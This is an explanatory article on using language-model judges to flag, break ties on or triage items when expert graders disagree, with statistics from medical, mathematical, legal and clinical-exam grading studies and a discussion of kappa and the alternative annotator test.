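# Language-model judges as tiebreakers and triage when expert graders disagree

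## What does a model judge do when expert graders disagree?

A model judge is a language model that receives a piece of work and grading instructions and returns a grade or a preference. AI developers use model judges mainly to grade the output of other AI systems, because qualified people are scarce and slow. For difficult work such as medical advice or a research-level proof, evaluators still rely on expert graders, people with professional knowledge of the field. Expert graders often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases from HealthBench, a large test of how well language models answer health questions. In each case, at least two physicians judged whether an answer met a written criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

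An item becomes a split item when the first-round graders give it different grades. Usually a senior expert with authority over the final grade settles it. Since 2024, some evaluators have also used a model judge, in roles that differ in who decides the final grade. The model can flag a grade that looks wrong, cast the deciding vote as a tiebreaker, or do triage by choosing which items get further expert review and which keep the grade they have.

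### One disputed proof, four arrangements

One example is a proof from June 2026 by ProofCouncil, an AI system from a largely academic team. The problem came from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. It concerned matroids, combinatorial objects that generalise linear independence. At a crucial step, the proof relied on a fact that was supposedly in the literature but isn't. One of the cited papers proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the missing fact was probably true and agreed that proving it would take substantial work, but they still debated whether the proof should get "major revisions" or "reject".

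In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) settled disagreements between expert graders without a model judge. They had 39 AI-written solutions to grade, because four systems had attempted ten problems each and a technical failure left one system an answer short. They recruited thirty referees, three for each problem, and hid the systems' identities behind random animal names. Two or three referees read each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions for clarification, but each had to reach an independent judgment on a four-step scale: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution a single final verdict, with published reasons. The board rejected the matroid proof.

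Now suppose the board had added a model judge to flag doubtful grades. For example, under a grading prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), the judge receives the problem, a correct reference solution, a marking scheme and the proof. It returns a whole-number score from 0 to 7, a brief assessment and a list of specific errors, which must be empty if the score is 7. Software can compare such a score with the grade on record and flag the grade if the two differ widely. For the matroid proof, a useful flag would point to the citation that covers only a special case. The flag would be most useful if every referee had missed the problem and passed the proof. The board would still decide whether to reopen the grade and what to change it to. Researchers have tried using model judges this way on clinical exams, among other places.

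A model judge that votes would receive the same material as the referees, preferably without their grades, and return a grade on the same four-step scale. A majority rule would then set the final grade. Suppose one referee recommends rejection and another recommends major revisions. If the model returns either of those grades, that grade wins. If it returns "minor revisions", there is no majority, and the evaluator needs another rule, such as taking the middle grade. People hold two of the three votes, but the model's vote decides when they split one to one. This would usually be the case in HealthBench, where Borgohain and Mariathas found that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most splits were ties.

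A model judge that routes items returns the next step for each one. It might receive the matroid proof along with both referees' reports and return "send to the board" or "keep the current grade". It can also work before any expert has seen the item. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI-written proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Their judge receives a problem and a candidate solution and returns REJECT or PASS. Only solutions that pass go to human experts, who set the final grade. No person looks at the rejected solutions, so the model has in effect set their grade.

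The appeal of routing is easy to put in numbers. Let *p* be the share of candidate solutions that are valid, TNR the share of invalid solutions that the judge rejects, and FNR the share of valid solutions that it wrongly rejects. The average number of solutions that experts must read for each valid one that reaches them is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

If one solution in ten is valid and there is no filter, graders read an average of 10 solutions for each valid one they find. A judge that rejects 60% of the invalid solutions and 5% of the valid ones reduces that to about 4.8. Because valid solutions to hard problems are rare, Nie and colleagues cap the share of valid solutions lost, then try to reject as many invalid ones as they can within that limit. On research-level problems, with a cap of 5%, their system rejected 58% of the invalid solutions, compared with 36% for repeated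 voting by the same underlying model.

### Why the graders disagree

Whether any of this helps depends on why the graders disagree. A grader may have overlooked or misread something in the work, the rubric (the written grading instructions) may allow more than one reading, or the graders may have a real difference of professional opinion.

First Proof describes an error that a grader could plausibly have missed through a slip. One AI-written proof, on a random differential equation, cited a result as if it held everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and that gap was the whole difficulty of the problem. The referees rejected the proof, but Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. If one referee had missed it, the referees would have disagreed, and pointing to the faulty citation would probably have settled the disagreement. Slips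 can also make a grader too harsh. A reviewer of a different proof queried a step that followed immediately from a textbook formula.

When a disagreement comes from a slip, a third grader, human or model, can settle it by finding the answer in the work itself, and the first two graders can then check the finding themselves. Checking a single proposed error is also easier than judging a whole solution. Nie and colleagues had the same model do both and measured how well its scores separated the good from the bad, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for single errors. A tiebreaker that names the error is therefore much more useful than one that returns only a grade.

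Graders can also disagree because the rubric is ambiguous. The two reviewers of ProofCouncil's answer to First Proof's opening problem gave different grades, though both thought the mathematics was correct. One had "essentially only expository concerns" and asked for minor revisions. The other found a misleading summary of the strategy in the middle of the proof, noted that nothing depended on it, and rated the solution essentially flawless. First Proof reserved that top grade for solutions with only stylistic problems, and rereading the proof can't settle whether a misleading summary is a stylistic problem.

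When graders disagree because they read the instructions differently, a ruling on the instructions resolves the split, and it should cover every item. The physics benchmark *PHYRD* (2026) contained a question about "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to its logarithm. Its evaluators accepted both readings for all models, provided that an answer stated its convention and kept to it. Abouzaid and colleagues made a similar ruling when referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began. A revision was minor if the reviewer felt so sure a specialist could fix the gap that nobody would need to review the correction. A tiebreaker would have picked one reading for one item, leaving the next pair of graders to have the same disagreement.

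Evaluators can also redesign the scale. In First Proof's second batch, missing citations and small mathematical gaps could both earn a solution "minor revisions". For the third, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The change mattered for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of the ten problems but cited the literature adequately in only four (First Proof, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tests its own system on the same problems, reports that correctness now runs from −1 to 1 and that a solution counts as correct at 0.5 or better. Averaging the referees' scores removes the need for a tiebreaker, although a single referee can still decide the outcome near the cut-off.

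In the remaining cases, graders agree about what the work contains and what the instructions mean, but weigh it differently. Two physicians may read the same advice and differ over how much risk a patient should run before going to hospital. The matroid split seems to be partly this kind of disagreement. First Proof used "reject" for a strategy that is "not clearly salvageable", and judging whether a plausible but unproved step can be saved partly means forecasting future research. A third vote on such an item produces a majority but no new information about the work. A more cautious tiebreaker would choose the other grade, with equal justification. The evaluator can report both grades, or let someone with recognised authority decide and give reasons, as First Proof's board did.

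The HealthBench data partly show how often each cause leads graders to disagree. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. Graders split on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, nearly the same as the 13.2% for questions with no tagged uncertainty. This is some evidence against the assumption that physicians disagree mainly because medicine is uncertain.

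But the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate a stable difference of opinion from a judgment that the same person might reverse a week later. Such reversals could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. An evaluator often won't know which of these causes produced a split, and a model judge's vote alone doesn't help identify it.

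### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same grade. OpenAI uses it to describe the automated grader for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. The rate depends on the grading scale. First Proof counted both "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" as passes, so the two reviewers of the opening problem agreed on a pass-or-fail scale, as did the referees who debated the matroid proof. Neither dispute affected the count of solved problems.

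The agreement rate also gives credit for luck. Two graders who pass most of what they see will often agree even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders agree on 80% of items and each passes 70%. By chance, they would both pass an item 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree 58% of the time. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The same 80% agreement gives a lower kappa when chance agreement is higher. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort grading criteria into types, observed agreement was 80% but chance agreement was 65%, so a version of kappa for more than two graders was only 0.43.

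Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item deserves the same grade. If two graders each pass 95% of items and agree on 92%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Kappa can therefore be low on an easy test even when the graders rarely disagree, so it helps to have both kappa and the raw agreement rate.

### CLEV: the tiebreaker without the experts

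Model judges also disagree with one another, and evaluators have copied the human procedure for settling it. The clearest version is CLEV, which Badshah and Sajjad (2025) introduced under its earlier name, *DAFE*. Two fairly cheap model judges each receive a question, a graded model's answer and a reference answer, and each returns True or False with a short explanation. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, a third model judge gives its own verdict and the majority wins. Because only two verdicts are possible, the third judge decides every split item, as a model tiebreaker would between two physicians.

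Badshah and Sajjad tested the method on short factual questions, treating the majority view of three graduate students as the correct grade. They needed the third judge when the first two disagreed, which happened on up to 20.3% of answers in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and up to 44.3% in FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events. In one comparison on AmbigQA, another question set, adding the third judge raised kappa with the students' majority from 0.467 to 0.773.

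These conditions make a tiebreaker's job easier, because when judges have a reference answer, many of their disputes come from simple mistakes. In one case, the graded model's answer matched the reference answer, "Hermann Müller", but a judge marked it wrong based on invented history. Another judge only has to compare the two names to settle the dispute. The experiment included nothing like a disagreement about how much medical risk is acceptable.

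Model judges, too, sometimes disagree for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a panel of three on every item and found kappas between pairs of judges from 0.58 to 0.77, with disagreements that reflected steady differences in strictness. When two of the judges disagree, the outcome therefore depends on how strict the third is. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training a model for olympiad mathematics, has its judges reconsider when their scores for a proof differ by more than two points out of seven. Every judge grades the proof again after receiving the others' assessments, and the lowest new score stands, a deliberately strict rule.

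CLEV saves money by using a third judge only when the first two disagree, so it can't catch errors that the first two share. One graded model, asked when the New England Patriots had last played the Miami Dolphins, gave a date in January 2023. The reference answer was November 24, 2024. A model judge passed the answer anyway and explained that it matched the information provided. When both of the first two judges make a mistake like that, they agree, and the third judge never receives the item.

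## Does agreement with experts show that a model judge can settle their disputes?

Evaluators usually justify a model judge by comparing how often it agrees with experts to how often experts agree with one another. In the main published comparisons, the two rates are often close. But much of that agreement comes from items that nobody disputes, so a judge that looks about as reliable as another expert overall may not be reliable on the disputed items a tiebreaker has to decide.

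### How close the judges come

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations. For a public set of 220 tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation ranked finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so the team also trained a model to make the same comparisons. This automated grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the human graders themselves.

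A five-point gap in agreement can mean a larger gap in accuracy. Suppose each comparison had one right answer out of two, and graders made their mistakes independently. Experts who agree with each other 71% of the time would then each be right about 82% of the time, while a model that agrees with them 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time. Real comparisons don't fully fit these assumptions, since some end in ties and some depend on taste. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the automated grader a full substitute for experts. Self-preference is a separate concern, because OpenAI's own models are among those it grades.

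For Scale AI's *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had professionals write 1,100 law and finance questions, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria for a good answer. They compared model judges with two experts on 101 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.54. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59.

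The order at the top reversed on a second measure, macro F1, where the experts scored 0.813 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.802. An F1 score combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of met criteria it finds, and macro F1 averages that with the same score for "not met". Taking both measures together, the best judges and the experts seem to have been about level. But PRBench's criteria writers had tried to remove much of the disagreement before any judge graded the answers, by designing objective criteria so that most readers would agree on whether an answer met them.

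HealthBench kept more of the disagreement between experts in its data. It used GPT-4.1 as the grader, and Borgohain and Mariathas report the model's macro F1 against physicians as 0.709. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the question. The agreement rate ranged from 55% to 75%, both between two physicians and between a physician and the model.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful of these comparisons. It uses MedQADE, a set of German clinical questions with short free-text answers. Five language models answered the questions. For 200 of the questions, ten physicians each marked every answer correct or incorrect, or abstained. Pairs of physicians agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.61. The best of nine model judges,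 Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority view at a kappa of 0.694.

A majority of ten physicians is less noisy than any single physician, so a competent grader will agree with the majority more often than with an individual. The judge's agreement with the majority therefore does not show that it beat the physicians. For a fairer comparison, Philipp and colleagues held out each physician in turn and compared that person with the majority of the other nine. The physicians averaged 0.709, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash and well above the second-best judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, at 0.616.

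These results are good evidence that a capable model judge can grade about as well, on average, as another qualified person. The judges were mostly small or fairly old models, so today's strongest models would probably do better.

### Where the agreement comes from

An evaluator has to separate disputed items from the rest to see how well a judge does on them. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, did this with UPHELD, a collection of scripted conversations. Language models wrote possible next lines, and five hired annotators rated each one, for example on whether it had the same content as the scriptwriter's line. All five gave the same rating for only about a quarter of the items.

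A judge that answered yes or no matched the annotators' most common rating on 93% of items where all five agreed, 80% where three or four agreed, and 75.5% where only two gave that rating. Agreement for a judge that used a five-point scale fell from 63% to 34% over the same range. The annotators weren't domain experts, and judging whether two lines of dialogue say the same thing differs from judging whether medical advice is safe. Still, there is reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because items that people find easy are often easy for a model too.

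A judge can therefore have a high average and still perform poorly on the items that split experts. Suppose experts grade 800 of 1,000 items unanimously and split on the other 200, and the evaluator later learns the correct grade for every item. Judge A is right on 93% of the unanimous items and 55% of the split ones. Judge B is worse on the unanimous items but much better on the split ones.

| | Right on 800 unanimous items | Right on 200 split items | Average |
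|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 744 (93%) | 110 (55%) | 85.4% |
| Judge B | 704 (88%) | 150 (75%) | 85.4% |
| Judge A, with a coin toss on split items | 744 (93%) | 100 (50%) | 84.4% |

The two judges have the same average, but B is far more useful as a tiebreaker. Replacing A's votes on the split items with coin tosses lowers its average by just one point. An evaluator who saw only the average could easily choose A, or miss that A's tiebreaking votes were close to random.

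### Ties with no majority to predict

The table depends on knowing the correct grade for each split item. Evaluators usually take the majority grade as correct when there are three or five graders, but HealthBench almost always had two, so there is no majority when they disagree.

When two physicians split on a yes-or-no criterion, any judge's verdict matches one and contradicts the other, so every judge gets exactly 50% agreement on that item. If all HealthBench cases had two graders and the physicians split on 22.5% of them, no judge could score above 88.75% agreement with individual physicians. A judge could reverse its vote on every tie without changing its agreement rate, so the rate gives no information about how the judge would break ties.

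A tiebreaker could instead try to predict what most physicians would say if many more of them graded the item. This is a reasonable target when most of them would agree. If 80 out of 100 physicians would pass an answer, two picked at random will still split on it 32% of the time, and a tiebreaking vote to pass matches the majority. But if only 50 out of 100 would pass it, there is no majority to predict. An evaluator who has only one vote each way can't tell these cases apart.

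Learning which physicians are strict and which are lenient wouldn't help a judge much either. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in HealthBench grades by source. The physician doing the grading accounted for 2.4% of it, the criterion being applied for 15.8%, and the particular case or chance for the remaining 81.8%.

They also found that physicians split mostly on borderline answers. The split rate was 1.9% among answers that met nearly all their criteria and 38.5% among those that met fewer than half. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the measure of quality came from the same physicians' grades, but a weaker version of the pattern remained when the analysis left out the grade in question. A deciding vote on a borderline answer may mostly reflect how strict the tiebreaker is.

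Borgohain and Mariathas point out that a benchmark with a single "correct" grade can't distinguish a model that made a mistake from one that agreed with the minority physician. They suggest exploring how well automated graders perform on contested cases, a question that HealthBench's good overall result doesn't answer.

An evaluator can create a reference grade for a disputed answer by asking another expert, as MedQADE did for the 3,600 questions outside its core set. Two physicians graded each answer, and 2,770 of the 18,000 answers had no majority. A tenth physician then graded the affected questions, which settled 2,537 (92%) of those answers. But a third vote can break a tie whether or not it is correct. One person's opinion decided the reference grade for those answers, and a judge that disagrees with it may agree with one of the first two physicians.

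A better test of a tiebreaker would use only items on which the experts split, and would compare the model's verdicts with rulings that there is independent reason to trust. Such a ruling could rest on a larger panel's clear majority, a senior expert's reasoned decision, or an error in the work that everyone accepts once someone points it out. These can lead to different verdicts, so an evaluator who wants the model to stand in for a senior expert should test it against senior experts. A model judge could predict a larger panel's verdicts well and still miss errors that a specialist would catch.

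### What kappa leaves out

Two judges with the same kappa can behave very differently when a decision depends on them.

Experts and model judges can differ in whether they ever abstain. MedQADE's physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of ratings for the easiest questions and 13.7% for the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians in kappa, could also abstain but never did in 19,000 ratings each.

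The published kappas don't reflect this, because Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the calculation. In one respect that favors the physicians, who could skip the answers they felt least able to judge while the best models graded everything. But the ability to abstain matters in a tiebreaker. The evaluator gets no warning from a judge that always returns a verdict, whereas a physician asked to settle a dispute outside their specialty can say so, and the evaluator can find someone else.

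More abstentions wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. The two weakest judges in the study abstained on 4% to 6% of ratings, and their abstentions had little relation to how hard the physicians found the question. An evaluator needs a judge that abstains on the items it is likely to get wrong, and the study didn't test whether any judge, human or model, did that.

Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) describe a model judge they built to detect sycophancy, which they define as inappropriate agreement with a user. To check the judge, three of the authors labeled 299 responses, discussed the cases where they differed, and could then revise their labels. The judge matched the majority label on 275 responses, with a kappa of 0.84. Kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.81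 to 0.94, so by the usual comparison the judge agrees with the annotators about as well as another annotator would.

In all 24 of its errors, the judge found sycophancy where the majority had found none. If it had made 12 errors in each direction, its kappa would still have been 0.84.

This lean is much more serious on the split items. The annotators disagreed two to one on 28 responses, and the judge sided with the majority on 22 of them, or 79%, compared with 93% when the annotators were unanimous. The published counts imply that the majority found sycophancy in 20 of the 28 responses and the judge found it in 26. A rule that called every disputed response sycophantic would have agreed with the majority 20 times, only two fewer than the judge.

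Twenty-eight items is a small sample, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the judge to compare experimental conditions, where a constant bias partly cancels out. If the judge were settling disputes, the bias wouldn't cancel out. Nearly every dispute would end in the same verdict, and the evaluator would have adopted a stricter definition of sycophancy without deciding to. A table comparing the judge's verdicts with the experts' grades on only the items where the experts disagreed would show this bias.

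### The alternative annotator test

"About as good as another expert" is a loose standard. To make it more precise, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human grader. For pass-or-fail grades, the test works as follows.

1. At least three people grade the same sample of items, typically 50 to 100, and the model grades them too.
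2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each item, the evaluator counts how many of the remaining graders agree with the model and how many agree with the person set aside. Whichever has the higher count wins the item, and if the counts are equal, both get credit.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. A significance test then checks whether the model's share exceeds the person's share minus an allowance, written ε.
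4. The evaluator repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance exists because a model is cheaper and faster than a person, so an evaluator might accept slightly worse grades from it. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger allowance when the human graders cost more: 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The allowance has a large effect on the results. When they varied it for four models from 2024, every model failed on all but one of ten datasets once the allowance fell below 0.05.

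*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, applies the test. Grading in this field varies a great deal even without AI. A pool of five reviewers graded 45 solutions to exam-style cases, some written by people, some by people working with AI and some by language models alone. Each solution received three blind reviews, and its highest and lowest grades were on average 24 points apart on a 100-point scale.

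The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points, and its kappa with them on pass or fail was 0.60. With an allowance of 0.15, it beat three of the five reviewers on the human-written solutions, so it passed the test. Claude Opus 4.7 also beat three, and four other judges failed. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weak. Each reviewer graded between 7 and 21 solutions, far fewer than the test calls for, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95.

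They also ran a version closer to testing the judge as an arbiter. The person who had written each case also graded the solutions, and the researchers checked whether the judge or the blind reviewers came closer to that grade. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini again did well enough to count as beating three of the five reviewers. On solutions written by language models, it beat none. A judge can easily fail with only 15 such solutions, but its correlation with the blind reviewers was also lower on them, at 0.64 against 0.76. This is a problem for AI evaluation, where models produce all the work to be graded. Even this version includes solutions the reviewers agreed about, and it allows the judge to be somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

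### A substitute grader or an arbiter

The test was designed to show whether a model can take one person's place on a panel, and it does. It is a poor guide to whether the model should decide when the panel splits, as a small example shows.

Suppose three experts grade 100 items pass or fail. They agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20. A judge gets 5 of the 80 wrong and sides with the lone dissenter on all 20 split items. If the evaluator sets aside the dissenter on a split item, the judge and the dissenter both disagree with the remaining two experts, so they tie. If the evaluator sets aside one of the other two experts instead, the remaining pair disagree, so the judge and the expert set aside each match exactly one of them and tie again.

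The judge therefore loses only the 5 unanimous items it got wrong, so its share is 0.95 and each expert's is 1.00. With an allowance of 0.2, or even 0.1, it beats all three experts and passes with a perfect score, even though it took the minority side in every dispute. A larger panel helps only partly. With five experts, siding with the minority counts against the judge when the split is four to one but not when it is three to two, so the test is least informative about the closest disputes.

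A real judge is unlikely to be this perverse, but one that chooses at random on split items, or always leans the same way, could pass just as easily.

A newer version of the test is stricter but has the same gap. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three designers of the original, removes the requirement that the same people grade every item. It repeatedly draws a panel of at least three human grades for each item, replaces one at random with the model's grade, and measures how much agreement within the panel changes. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt.

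The judge in the example would fail this version of the test, because its 5 errors on unanimous items would raise the panel's disagreement by about a quarter. Its votes on the split items would still not count against it, because a panel split two to one stays split two to one when the judge replaces one of the majority and gives the minority grade. The test also needs three human grades per item, so an evaluator could not run it on most of HealthBench.

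Omar and colleagues say that a model that passes their test preserves the signal the human graders share, and they recommend the test only where people agree at least fairly well. This is a sound basis for using a model as an additional grader. If it makes about as many mistakes as a person and the other graders can outvote it, a few bad grades will do limited damage. A tiebreaker, however, is used only where the shared signal is weakest, and nobody can outvote it.

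The allowance is also hard to justify for an arbiter. It lets a model replace a person despite being measurably worse, because the model costs less. An arbiter between two experts should normally be better than either of them, at least on the point in dispute. Calderon and colleagues themselves set the allowance to zero when the claim is that a model outperforms people, and they compare the model with known correct answers rather than with other graders.

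They also prove that, for pass-or-fail grades, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's verdict. Such a judge would be an excellent extra member of a panel, but it would have no majority to follow when two experts disagreed. If two out of three experts missed the faulty citation in a proof, it would pass the proof too.

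## Can a model judge find grades that experts got wrong?

A model judge doesn't need to be as accurate to flag a grade as to cast a deciding vote, because a person checks the flagged grade before anything changes. That makes flags attractive to people who run exams. Tes (2024) reported that AQA, England's biggest exam board, planned to compare AI marks with senior markers' marks and use the results to find individual markers who were marking inaccurately. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) suggest that a large gap between an AI mark and a human mark could be used to flag student work for review, although they consider AI too shallow and inconsistent to set the mark itself.

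There is fairly good evidence that a model judge can find grades that experts got wrong. Grades that a capable judge disagrees with are much more likely to be wrong than grades it agrees with. It is harder to measure how many wrong grades the judge misses. Sometimes, too, a grade is called wrong only because the model and the reviewers couldn't confirm it from the same incomplete record.

### A clinical exam with 882 disputed scores

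In a history-taking exam, a medical student interviews a person trained to play a patient, while an examiner scores a checklist of things the student should ask about. The examiner works in real time and can easily miss a question or give credit for one the student never asked. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater*, tested whether a language model could catch these errors afterwards. They gave a DeepSeek model a scoring rubric and the transcripts of 240 interviews, which covered 8,405 checklist items in total. The model's score matched the examiner's on 7,523 items and differed on 882.

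Three experts then re-scored the 882 disputed items without seeing either original score. At least two of the three agreed on 818 of them. The model matched this majority on 65.5% of the 818 items, and the examiner matched it on 27.9%. As counts, that is roughly:

| Whose score the experts' majority matched | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | 536 | 65.5% |
| The examiner's | 228 | 27.9% |
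| Neither | 54 | 6.6% |

The flags led the experts to about 590 examiner errors (536 + 54), and about 228 flags were false alarms. On the 54 items in the last row, the model correctly flagged the examiner's score, but its own score was also wrong. If software had replaced the examiner's score with the model's, 282 of the 818 items would have had a wrong score, including 228 that the examiner had scored correctly.

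Most of the examiners' errors seem to have come from grading too generously. When the experts gave an item zero, the examiner had also given it zero only 26.1% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the model. The experts' corrections changed 29.2% of the grade bands based on the examiners' scores, or about 70 out of 240. They would also have changed 19.2% of the bands based on the model's scores, which is a good reason to use the model to flag grades for review and leave the grading to people.

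### Precision, recall and the errors nobody flags

A flagging system's precision is the share of its flags that point to a real error, and its recall is the share of real errors that it flags. In the clinical exam, precision was 72% (590 of 818 flags).

Measuring recall requires checking for errors the model didn't flag. If the examiner and the model both gave credit for a question the student never asked, their scores match, so a review of flagged items misses the error. Feng and colleagues therefore also had experts check a sample of 752 matching scores. The experts found 7 errors and confirmed the other 99.1%. At that rate, the full set of 7,523 matching scores would contain about 70 errors, though with a sample this size the true number could plausibly be between about 35 and 145.

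Adding these to the 590 gives about 660 examiner errors, so recall was about 89%, with a plausible range of 80% to 94%. The examiners did better over the whole exam than on the disputed items, where at least one of the two scores had to be wrong and which are the only items the 27.9% figure covers. Leaving out the 64 items on which the experts had no majority, the examiners were right on about 92% of all items and the model on about 96%. Both were wrong on about 124 items, compared with about 28 if their errors had been independent.

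With the flags, experts had to re-score about 1.5 disputed items for each examiner error they found. They would have needed to re-score about 13 if they had picked items at random.

The estimate of recall depends heavily on the small check of matching scores. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes, reports an author review of all 530 cases on which two model judges disagreed and a random 100 on which they agreed. The review overturned 10 of the 100. If 10% of the matching scores in the clinical exam had also been wrong, about 750 errors would have gone unflagged and recall would have been 44%. The flagged items would have been the same, so precision would still have been 72%.

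Medical statisticians know this problem from "discrepant resolution", in which researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an older one and use a third test only where the first two disagree. The FDA, the US medical regulator, rejects this as a way to measure accuracy. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the agency says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from the disputed cases alone. Researchers also have to re-check some of the cases on which the tests agree, and the third test has to be a true reference standard. Feng and colleagues met the first condition, but it is less clear that they met the second.

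An evaluator can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques of code. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but they also contained more quibbles and invented bugs. The team could adjust how strongly the system favored long critiques, but didn't know which balance would help human graders most. With numerical grades, an evaluator makes a similar choice when deciding how large a gap between grades should trigger a flag.

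A judge that flags every grade has perfect recall but is useless, and a small change to the prompt can produce one. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade 570 students' computer-vision exams, each of which two people had already graded. They added a short preamble telling the model to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit if the code didn't run correctly. With this preamble, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error more than three times the typical gap between the two human graders, and three of them gave nearly every student zero.

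On a second exam, the same preamble made seven of the models more accurate, because they had graded too generously without it. The strongest closed models shifted much less. Before asking experts to review the grades a judge flags, an evaluator should test the judge on the kind of work it will grade, using the exact prompt.

### What the transcript leaves out

In the clinical exam, both the model and the experts who checked its flags worked from transcripts, while the examiner saw the interview. If a student asked about smoking but the transcript omitted the question, the examiner would give credit and the model wouldn't. The experts, reading the same transcript, would agree with the model, and a correct score would be recorded as an examiner error. Hiding the original scores from the experts doesn't prevent this.

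More than 154 of the 536 items decided in the model's favor (29%) would have to be transcript faults to reverse the main result. That seems like a lot for an exam that mostly tests whether students ask the right questions, since a decent transcript should contain those questions. Such a high rate would be more plausible for items about a student's manner.

The experts also found the disputed items hard. Their agreement was only 0.45, measured by a version of kappa for more than two graders. But the model kept its lead when Feng and colleagues counted only the items on which all three experts agreed.

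Flags are still useful despite these doubts. Even with 154 transcript faults, 53% of the flags would have pointed to a real error, while about 1% of the unflagged scores were wrong. The low error rate among matching scores also seems fairly trustworthy, because a person who saw the interview and a model that read the transcript gave the same score, and a line missing from the transcript would usually have made them disagree.

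The size of the model's lead over the examiner and the claim that it could replace a second human examiner are much less certain. Feng and colleagues say that showing this would take a reference standard that doesn't rely on transcripts. Video could provide one. *eOSCE stations live versus remote evaluation and scores variability*, a study of clinical exams that mainly tested communication and history-taking, found remote evaluation as reliable as live evaluation. Experts could watch recordings of the disputed moments and check whether the student had asked the question.

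### School writing and the missing AI howler

No More Marking, a company that assesses writing mostly for schools in England, has far more data and weaker checks. It first asked a language model to give each piece of writing a mark, but some of the results were baffling. It then switched to comparative judgment, in which the model sees two pieces and chooses the better one.

Software turns thousands of these choices into a scale. A standard way to do this is to give each piece a number and assume that a piece numbered *a* beats a piece numbered *b* with probability

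1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

The software then finds the scores that best fit all the recorded choices. Beating a strong piece raises a score more than beating a weak one. The scores also let you compare two pieces that no judge saw together. No More Marking's scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40.

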